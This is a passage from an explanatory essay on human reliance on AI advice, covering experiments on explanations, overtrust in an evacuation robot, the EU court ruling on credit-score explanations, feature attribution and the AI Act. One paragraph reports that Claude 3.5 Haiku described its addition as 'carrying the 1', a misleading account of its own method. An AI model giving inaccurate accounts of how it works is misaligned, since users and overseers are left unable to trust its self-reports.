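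The differences in recovery among the four groups were not statistically significant (*p* = .055), so the study does not establish that fluent prose hides errors. If the kind of support had no effect, chance alone would produce differences at least this large in about 5.5% of such experiments, just above the usual 5% cut-off. In a study this small, that result is weak evidence of an effect rather than evidence of no effect.

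The two groups also saw different errors, Claude's in the explanation group and DCNet's in the probability group, on puzzles the researchers had selected separately. If Claude's mistakes were on harder puzzles, recovery would have been lower even without an explanation. A cleaner experiment would show people the same wrong answers with and without the explanation.

Even if we take the rates at face value, the better kind of support depends on how often the AI is wrong. In this experiment the AI was right 60% of the time, and the formula gives 57% accuracy with explanations and 60.5% with probabilities. If the AI were right 90% of the time and people responded the same way, accuracy would be higher with explanations (77%) than with probabilities (72%), because there would be few errors to catch and many correct answers to accept. Copying every answer would then give 90%, though a user might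 still prefer to catch more errors if each one did serious harm.

Cohen and colleagues also calculated the effect of a simple rule that accepted the option DCNet rated most probable if it led the next by more than 10 percentage points, and otherwise kept the participant's answer. In the probability group, the rule would have raised accuracy from 60.5% to 69.5%. It would have accepted 95.0% of DCNet's correct answers and recovered from 31.2% of its errors, slightly fewer than the participants did. The participants had seen the same probabilities, so they lost accuracy mainly by not accepting DCNet's correct answers.

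### Explanations for logic questions

The third experiment gave 80 new participants ten logical reasoning questions from the LSAT, the US law school admission test. ChatGPT-5 supplied the answers, and the researchers again kept its accuracy at 60%. An explanation written by human experts replaced the heatmap.

| Support | Agreement | Error recovery | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
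| ChatGPT's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
| Experts' explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| ChatGPT's stated probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |

This time the language model's explanations clearly worked best, and their readers were the only group to do better than the AI alone. They still left more than half of its errors uncorrected. The evidence is firmer for accuracy than for recovery, because the paper reports an identical test statistic for both, probably through a copying error.

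The probabilities did not help here because, according to the first version of the paper, ChatGPT often gave its chosen answer a very high probability whether or not it was right. DCNet's probabilities on the puzzles followed its accuracy more closely. *Too Sure for Our Own Good* reports that miscalibrated confidence scores raised people's accuracy by only about 2%, as people tended to accept wrong advice given with high confidence and reject correct advice given with low confidence.

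Informative confidence scores can be as useful as explanations. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020), people and AI together did better than either alone on every task, but adding explanations did no better than showing the AI's confidence alone. *Engaging with AI* (2025) found that showing confidence improved how people relied on the AI, while explanations did not immediately change it.

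Cohen and colleagues changed their conclusion during 2026. The first version of their paper, *The Persuasion Paradox*, concluded that explanations can increase confidence and reliance without improving performance, "and in some cases undermining" it. According to SmarterArticles' *When AI Should Not Explain Itself* (2026), the revision of 18 August kept the 16.2% and 37.5% figures but dropped the word "persuasion". The revised abstract concludes that "no single support strategy is universally effective".

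The revised conclusion fits the data better, because the logic questions were an exception to the first version's general claim. The puzzle participants also trusted prose less than the probabilities, rating it 3.95 out of 5 on average compared with 4.54, though this difference was not significant either.

### Explanations that users can check

The first version of the paper suggests why the two tasks gave different results. People have to turn a written explanation of a visual puzzle back into shapes and hold them in mind, whereas they can compare an explanation of a logic question directly with the passage because both are text. The researchers had also asked ChatGPT to comment on every answer option, which may have helped participants notice that another option was better. The experiments used different AI models as well as different tasks, so they can't establish which of these differences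 mattered.

Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues developed a more general version of this idea in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2023). SmarterArticles describes their five studies, in which 731 people worked through mazes with help from a simulated AI. Vasconcelos and colleagues argue that people weigh the effort of checking an answer against what they stand to gain. On this view, an explanation reduces over-reliance when it makes checking easier, and many earlier explanations failed because reading them was no easier than doing the task.

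An explanation can help users check an answer even if it misdescribes how the model reached it. Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote that it had "carried the 1" when it added 36 and 59, which was at best a misleading account of its method. But anyone can use column addition to confirm that the answer is 95. A faithful account, that the total was near 92 and ended in 5, would be harder to use because the user would first have to check the estimate. The misleading account is therefore more useful for checking this sum, but less useful for predicting which other sums the model will get wrong.

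An explanation that people can't easily check may just make the answer more persuasive. Khanna, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *When Medical AI Explanations Help and When They Harm*, studied 3,855 diagnostic decisions by 257 medical students. The AI was right 73% of the time. Explanations raised the students' accuracy by 6.3 percentage points in those cases and lowered it when the AI was wrong. The same explanations would presumably do more harm with a less accurate AI.

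iStart's *AI explanations may do more harm than good* describes a similar result from reviewers who screened real entries to a social impact challenge. Recommendations from a language model improved their decisions. Adding a written explanation made them follow the recommendations more often, but did not improve the decisions further.

Making people more sceptical of a model's advice does not necessarily help them judge when to follow it. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) tested whether three ways of presenting a language model's advice improved 400 participants' reliance on it. The three methods reduced over-reliance but generally failed to improve appropriate reliance. In some cases people became more confident after wrongly accepting or rejecting the advice.

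### How well people judge their own work with AI

People who use AI also have to judge how well they and the system did together. In *Performance and Metacognition Disconnect when Reasoning in Human-AI Interaction*, Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2025) asked 246 people to answer 20 LSAT questions with access to ChatGPT-4o. Participants had to send it at least one message per question.

People using ChatGPT averaged 13.0 correct answers but thought they had got 16.5 right. In an earlier study, 3,543 people who answered the same questions without AI averaged 9.5. The paper describes the improvement as three points and the overestimate as four, although both are about 3.5. ChatGPT alone averaged 13.65, slightly more than the people using it.

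Participants also guessed that ChatGPT alone would have solved about 18 of the questions, so they may have overrated themselves mainly because they overrated ChatGPT. Most (59%) described relying on it heavily, for example by copying in the question and accepting the answer.

The second study, with 452 people, had its own comparison group and promised a bonus for accurate estimates.

| Group | People | Actual score | Estimated score | Overestimate |
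|---|---|---|---|---|
| With ChatGPT | 245 | 13.3 | 17.1 | 3.8 |
| Without AI | 207 | 9.7 | 13.6 | 3.9 |

People without AI overestimated their scores by just as much, so the overestimate is not good evidence that ChatGPT made anyone overconfident. ChatGPT raised people's scores, and their estimates rose by about the same amount. Their confidence in individual answers distinguished right answers from wrong ones about equally well with ChatGPT (average AUROC 0.62) and without it (0.61).

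The researchers also found that people who reported more technical knowledge of AI overestimated their scores more. Robin Welsch, one of the researchers, says in Aalto University's *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance* that "higher AI literacy brings more overconfidence", but this claim is stronger than the data support. The correlation was about 0.2 in both studies, so technical knowledge accounts for about 4% of the variation in overestimates. Participants also rated their own knowledge, and people who overrate their test scores may overrate their grasp of AI too.

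### The evacuation robot

In the best-known experiment on automation bias with robots, described in Georgia Tech's *In Emergencies, Should You Trust a Robot?* (2016), volunteers followed a machine labelled "Emergency Guide Robot" to a conference room. A hidden researcher controlled the robot, so the experiment tested the people, not an AI system. With some volunteers, the robot first went into the wrong room and drove in a circle twice. Once the volunteers were in the conference room with the door closed, the researchers filled the hallway with artificial smoke, which set off an alarm. The robot then pointed towards an exit at the back of the building, away from the marked doorway the volunteers had come in through.

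*Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios* reports that all 26 people in the main experiment followed the robot, although half had just seen it perform badly. The study had 42 volunteers in total, including several who had seen the robot stop and heard from an experimenter that it had broken down. People questioned its directions only when it made obvious errors during the emergency itself. Even then, some followed it towards a dark room blocked by furniture.

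The researchers suggest that the robot became an authority figure under time pressure. But following it was somewhat reasonable in the main experiment, because it pointed to a real exit, and a robot that gets lost on the way to a meeting might still have accurate information about the location of a fire. Most of the volunteers were students, who may have doubted that a university would put them in danger. *Conventions and research challenges in considering trust with socially assistive robots*, a review, notes that people in one study followed a robot partly because they were enthusiastic about taking part in an experiment.

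Later studies have mostly used simulations. Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2023) used virtual reality in *Investigating Human-Robot Overtrust During Crises* because, they say, staging real crises would be prohibitively difficult. In an earlier simulation by Nayyar, Zoloty and colleagues (2020), a robot directed people one way while a crowd went another. People were more likely to follow the robot when it gave an explanation, even an uninformative one. The uninformative explanation is the clearest case here of one that increased reliance without giving people anything to check.

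Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, asked people to distinguish enemy fighters from civilians in a simulation. People often reversed their judgements when a robot disagreed with them, even though it disagreed at random.

*Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of ethical decisions in a military setting, found more resistance. Participants often questioned whether a robot adviser could understand morality, and none mentioned following it blindly. But their comments are weak evidence of what influenced them. In Nisbett and Wilson's stocking study, shoppers denied that the stockings' position had affected their choice, although it had.

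*Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)* (2026) compared robots that showed different degrees of awareness of their own failures. When the robot had merely frozen, the degree of awareness it showed made no significant difference to people's trust. Ratings of the robot did depend partly on its previous failure and on whether it had shown awareness of it. People can therefore take a robot's record into account when they rate it, even if they might still follow it in an emergency.

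### Accountability instead of trust

Joanna Bryson (2018) thinks trust is the wrong aim. In *AI & Global Governance*, she describes trust as a relationship between peers, in which one believes the other's promises, and argues that a person and a program are not peers. She says people should not need to trust an AI system, because its developers can make it possible to know how likely it is to do its task and to hold the developers responsible if it causes damage.

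This requires records of how a company built and tested its software, and of what the software did. Bryson argues that AI is not too complex for this, because societies have held banks and governments to account for centuries, even though the brains of the people who run them are far harder to inspect than any program. Bryson also opposes treating AI systems as legally responsible, because they do not fear losing money or liberty as people do, and companies could use them to escape blame.

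Bryson's approach suits systems that describe themselves badly, since it relies on records and outside tests. Driverless cars are Bryson's main example of accountability that works, and the Cruise collision partly supports it. The taxi's data allowed a detailed reconstruction, but regulators can use such records only if they can obtain them, and the company's first written reports to the federal regulator left out the dragging.

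It can also be harder than Bryson suggests to know how likely a system is to perform its task. Nothing in KataGo's results against professionals suggested that a weak opponent could nearly always beat it. Accountability mostly takes effect after the damage is done, but a doctor has to accept or reject an AI's diagnosis beforehand. Accountability could still help the doctor indirectly if liability gave the developer a reason to test the system on more kinds of patients and publish the results.

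### A proof that a computer can check

When users can check a mathematical proof completely, they may not need to trust the AI system that wrote it or ask it for an explanation. In 2024, Google DeepMind's AlphaProof solved three of the six problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. It wrote its proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step.

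Mathematicians could accept these proofs without understanding them or knowing how AlphaProof had found them, because a proof with a mistake would have failed Lean's check. People still had to translate the problems into Lean and check the translations, but that is usually a smaller job than checking a long proof. Few other tasks allow a check this thorough. For example, nobody can write down what makes a diagnosis correct in a form that a computer can verify step by step.

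A computer can confirm that a theorem is true without helping anyone understand why. Mathematicians who want to use the proof's ideas elsewhere will still need someone to explain them.

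## A refused phone contract and the legal right to an explanation

Unlike the people in those experiments, someone refused a loan or contract by an automated system cannot overrule it. To challenge the decision, they need reasons from a company that may prefer to keep them secret. The leading European case on this problem began with a phone contract that would have cost 10 euros a month.

### The case of CK

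A mobile phone operator in Austria refused a contract to a woman identified in court papers as CK, because an automated assessment by the company Dun & Bradstreet Austria (D&B) had rated her credit standing too low. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Austrian data protection authority ordered D&B to give CK "meaningful information about the logic involved", as the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires. D&B went to court, arguing that a trade secret protected everything it had not already told her. It lost in October 2019 because it had said only that it gave certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting", and the court found that CK could not work out from this how D&B had reached her score.

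D&B still told her nothing more, and the City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the decision, ruled that the company had done enough. CK challenged that ruling before a court in Vienna. The court appointed an expert, who listed what D&B should disclose at a minimum:

- the personal data it had used, such as her date of birth, address and sex
- the mathematical formula
- the value it had given her for each factor
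- the ranges within which different data received the same value

The expert also wanted D&B to list the scores it had produced by the same rule in the six months before and after CK's, so that CK could check its account. She had good reason to check, because the information D&B had sent her showed a very good credit standing, although the actual assessment had led to the refusal.

### What the Court required

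The Vienna court asked the EU's highest court how much D&B had to reveal. On 27 February 2025 the judges ruled that CK had a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. Legal scholars had argued for years about whether the GDPR contained such a right. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recounts one objection, that the regulation mentions an explanation of the decision only in a recital, a non-binding introductory passage.

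The Court reasoned that people need to understand the reasons for a fully automated decision to use their GDPR right to contest it effectively. A company therefore does not meet its duty by handing over a complex formula or describing every step of the calculation, because neither is concise and intelligible enough. The complexity of the system does not excuse the company from explaining it. The Court suggested that for a credit profile, it might be enough to tell the person how much a change in their data would have changed the result. D&B also had to explain why the result it gave CK differed from the one that led to the refusal.

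A company that wants to protect a trade secret must show the material to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs both sides' interests and decides how much the person may see. This ruled out an Austrian law that generally denied access whenever it would reveal a business secret. But the Court did not adopt the expert's list or say that CK must receive enough information to verify the explanation herself. If a company gives a false explanation, an authority with access to the system may be needed to discover it.

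The right covers only decisions that are fully automated and have legal or similarly serious effects. Rijo (2026) notes in *Explaining automated decision-making* that a company can't avoid the duty to explain by having an employee rubber-stamp each score. In an earlier case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court had held that a score can itself count as the decision if the company receiving it relies on it heavily. An agency like D&B can therefore owe CK an explanation even though she was never its customer.

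Austria's Supreme Administrative Court (Verwaltungsgerichtshof, 2026) has since limited who can use the right. In June, it decided a case in which a mail-order company had looked up a man's credit score. The data protection authority had ordered the credit agency to explain the score, and a lower court had upheld the order because a bad score could lead to an automatic refusal of payment by instalments or invoice. The Supreme Administrative Court overturned the lower court's ruling because nobody had established that any such decision had been made about the man. On this reading, people can demand an explanation after a refusal, but not to find out beforehand how a score might count against them.

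Even people who qualify may wait years. According to PPC Land's *Austrian court mandates greater transparency in automated credit decisions* (2025), a court applied the new standard in May 2025 to another complaint, dating from December 2018, and gave the agency four weeks to comply. The agency had denied having any specific scores for the complainant, and it emerged only in court that the agency had sent some to other companies.

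### Dividing a score among its inputs

One standard way to produce the kind of explanation the Court described is feature attribution, which divides a score among the inputs that produced it. This is simplest for a linear score, which multiplies each input by a fixed weight and adds up the results:

contribution = weight × (applicant's value − average value)

Suppose a lender starts everyone at 500 points and accepts scores of 520 or more. The table shows an invented applicant.

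| Input | Weight | Applicant | Average | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly income (thousands of euros) | 2 | 30 | 40 | −20 |
| Late payments | −40 | 2 | 0.5 | −60 |
| Years at current address | 5 | 1 | 7 | −30 |

The applicant scores 485, and the average person scores 595. The three contributions add up to the difference of −110, and late payments account for more than half of it.

In a complex model, an input has no fixed weight because its effect depends on the other inputs. Suppose a model takes 60 points off only if an applicant has both a low income and a recent move. We can start from a typical person with neither and put in the details of an applicant with both, one at a time. If the income goes in first, it changes nothing, and the move then lowers the score by 60 points. In the other order, the income lowers it by 60. An input's Shapley value, a concept from game theory,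 is its average effect over every possible order, so here each input gets −30. For a linear score, the order makes no difference, and the method gives the same contributions as the formula above.

Twenty inputs can be ordered in more than two quintillion ways, so software usually relies on shortcuts or estimates. The best-known tool is SHAP. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) describes it as one of the most widely used methods for explaining a model from outside.

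These numbers are easy to misread. An applicant who sees −30 for income and −30 for the move might expect to gain 30 points by earning more, but would gain all 60. The contributions also depend on the comparison group. If the lender compared our first applicant with other young people, who had lived at their address for one year on average, the address would contribute nothing, even though the model would give the applicant the same score.

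### The smallest change that alters the decision

A counterfactual explanation gives the smallest change to the inputs that would have altered the decision. The applicant in the table needs 35 more points. One fewer late payment, 17,500 euros more income, or seven more years at the same address would have been enough. Which of these changes is smallest depends on how the lender compares a late payment with a euro of income or a year at an address. A lender that reports only one of them gives a true but incomplete explanation, and the applicant may not be able to act on it.

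Günther and colleagues show how a correct counterfactual can mislead someone who acts on it. In their example, a bank refuses a loan to a 32-year-old who earns $50,000 a year and has $4,000 in her account, and tells her to raise the balance to $14,000. She plans to earn $5,000 more a year, save it, and apply again at 34. Her plan assumes that the advice will still hold when she is older and earns more, and that a balance above $14,000 would be at least as good. A simple model might satisfy these assumptions, but a complex one might not, and she cannot tell which the bank uses. In one model the researchers plotted, increasing working hours beyond the suggested change reversed the favourable result.

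They propose that companies add an "explanation card" stating when the advice holds. Their sample card, for a model trained on German credit data, advises an applicant to open a savings account and put 100 Deutschmarks in it. It says this works only if the applicant does not also open a checking account, a condition few applicants would have guessed.

A strange counterfactual can also give someone grounds for a complaint. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (2026) describes a credit model that refused an applicant but accepted the same applicant when the amount requested rose by 38. A lender would struggle to defend treating someone as a better risk because they asked for slightly more money.

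Both methods run the model on altered inputs and record the outputs, much as researchers do when they edit a language model's prompt, so neither requires the model to have self-knowledge. A system can be highly explainable without it. The linear score in the table, for example, has no self-knowledge, but it is a single line of arithmetic that anyone can explain completely.

Both methods describe what a model does but don't assess whether that is justified. SmarterArticles' *The Hollow Explanation* (2026) reports that three researchers in Germany have shown mathematically that people cannot use the most popular methods to tell whether a decision about them was wrong. People can still use them to see what to check. If the contribution of −60 comes from two late payments and one of them was somebody else's, the applicant can have the record corrected. It is harder to argue that 40 points is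 too much for a late payment, because that requires evidence about how other borrowers with late payments behaved.

### Models that people can read

Some researchers prefer to avoid these methods in high-stakes decisions. *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation* (2026) argues that someone who challenges a SHAP explanation is challenging only an approximation of the model, and that nearly identical cases can receive very different explanations. The first objection seems too broad, since a counterfactual is an actual output of the model that anyone with access can confirm by rerunning it. The objection applies better to a method such as LIME, which fits a simple model to the complex model's behaviour around a single case and then explains the simple model.

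The alternative is to make the decision with a model that people can read, such as a short list of rules or a points table like the one above. The explanation is then faithful because it is the model itself. The best-known advocate of this approach is the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, whom Günther and colleagues list among the critics of outside explanations.

Rudin argues that complex models often have little or no accuracy advantage over simple ones on records with a modest number of meaningful columns, such as credit files. A lender can test this by training both kinds of model on the same past loans and comparing their errors on loans not used in training. The common objection that simple models make more mistakes does hold for some tasks, such as Go, where nobody has written a points table that plays as well as KataGo.

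The comparison should also include errors that people correct afterwards. Suppose a complex model makes 2,000 mistakes on 10,000 applications and a readable one makes 2,100, of which 1,050 are wrongful refusals. If a tenth of the people wrongly refused by the readable model could spot the mistake and have it reversed, while nobody could with the complex model, the readable model would end with 1,995 mistakes, five fewer than the complex one. These numbers are invented, and a tenth may be optimistic, because people can point out a false entry in their file but can't easily prove they would have repaid a loan they never received.

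Decision trees, which are series of yes-or-no questions, are a readable type of model, but a large tree can still be unreadable. The model that rewarded a larger request was a deep tree with many branches. A shallow tree in the same paper refused another applicant under a rule with only two conditions, one about the person's checking account and one about the length of the loan. Anyone could see what the rule was, although it was wrong in this case, since the data recorded the applicant as a good risk.

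The model behind CK's score may have been easy to understand. The expert asked for a formula, a value for each factor and the ranges that earned each value, which suggests a fairly simple points system. But that could not help CK while D&B refused to let her see the model.

### What the AI Act adds

The EU's 2024 AI Act sets extra requirements for systems it classes as high-risk. These include systems that assess people's creditworthiness, except those used to detect fraud.

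Article 13 requires a system's provider, usually its developer, to design the system so that the organisation using it can interpret the output. The provider must also supply instructions that describe the system's accuracy and limits. Article 14 requires the system to be designed so that people can oversee it effectively. They must be able to understand its limits, stay alert to automation bias, override its output and stop it.

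Article 86 gives the person affected the right to obtain "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the decision and of the decision's main elements, in the wording reproduced by Springlex's *Article 86 Right to explanation of individual decision-making* (2024). The deployer, the organisation that uses the system, must provide them. According to Agent Liability EU's *EU AI Act Article 86*, this duty applies even if a human took part in the decision, unlike the GDPR's rules on fully automated decisions. In a case like CK's, where the credit agency had to explain its score under the GDPR, the phone operator might therefore have to explain the decision under the AI Act.

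Some of these duties do not apply yet. In July 2026 the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* postponed most of the rules for high-risk systems, mainly because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The table shows the position for a credit-scoring system in early December 2026.

| Rule | What it covers | Status |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 15 | Explaining fully automated decisions | Applies |
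| Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18 | Explaining credit assessments that involve automated processing, with human review on request | Applies since 20 November 2026 |
| AI Act, Article 13 | Transparency towards the organisation using the system | Postponed to 2 December 2027 |
| AI Act, Article 14 | Human oversight | Postponed to 2 December 2027 |
| AI Act, Article 86 | Explaining individual decisions | Formally applies since 2 August 2026, but its use is uncertain |

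The Consumer Credit Directive may matter most to borrowers for now. According to SmarterArticles, the duty to explain applies whenever the assessment involves automated processing, so a lender cannot avoid it by having an employee make the final decision.

It is unclear whether Article 86 has any effect before December 2027. According to EdLaw's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*, which reproduces the amended text, the Act has applied since 2 August 2026, except for a list of parts that does not include Article 86. But the article covers only decisions based on high-risk systems, and the rules for classifying a system as high-risk do not apply until December 2027. A company could argue that until then it has no high-risk system to explain. An applicant could reply that lawmakers postponed other articles by name but not this one. The text supports both arguments,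 and a court may have to choose between them.

Article 111 of the Act exempts high-risk systems put on the market before the postponed rules take effect, unless their design later changes significantly. Public authorities must make their systems comply by August 2030 regardless, but a private lender could keep using an old scoring model indefinitely. Tech Policy Press' *EU's AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight* reports critics' concern that the delay weakens the law at a critical moment. The GDPR has no exemption for older systems, so a person in CK's position would still have the right she won.

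### Missing records

A company may have a duty to explain a decision but lack the information to do so. In *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?* (November 2026), Piernot described how an automated decision often passes through models, data sources and business rules that belong to different organisations. A company that uses an outside AI service often logs the inputs and outputs, but it may not log the model's version and settings, the documents it retrieved, the threshold for acceptance or any later processing of the result.

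Both methods of explanation need these records. To find out whether a higher income would have changed a refusal, someone has to rerun the original model with the same settings and threshold. If the provider has since updated the model, the test shows what the new model would do, which may differ from what the original would have done. A bank that received only a score from an outside agency cannot run the test.

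Delay makes this worse. CK was refused before October 2019, and the Court did not say what D&B owed her until more than five years later. Cruise's taxi had recorded enough data for engineers to reconstruct its collision in detail, but no rule yet requires a private lender to keep an equally full record of a refusal. Article 12 of the AI Act will require high-risk systems to log events automatically, but this duty has been postponed to December 2027.
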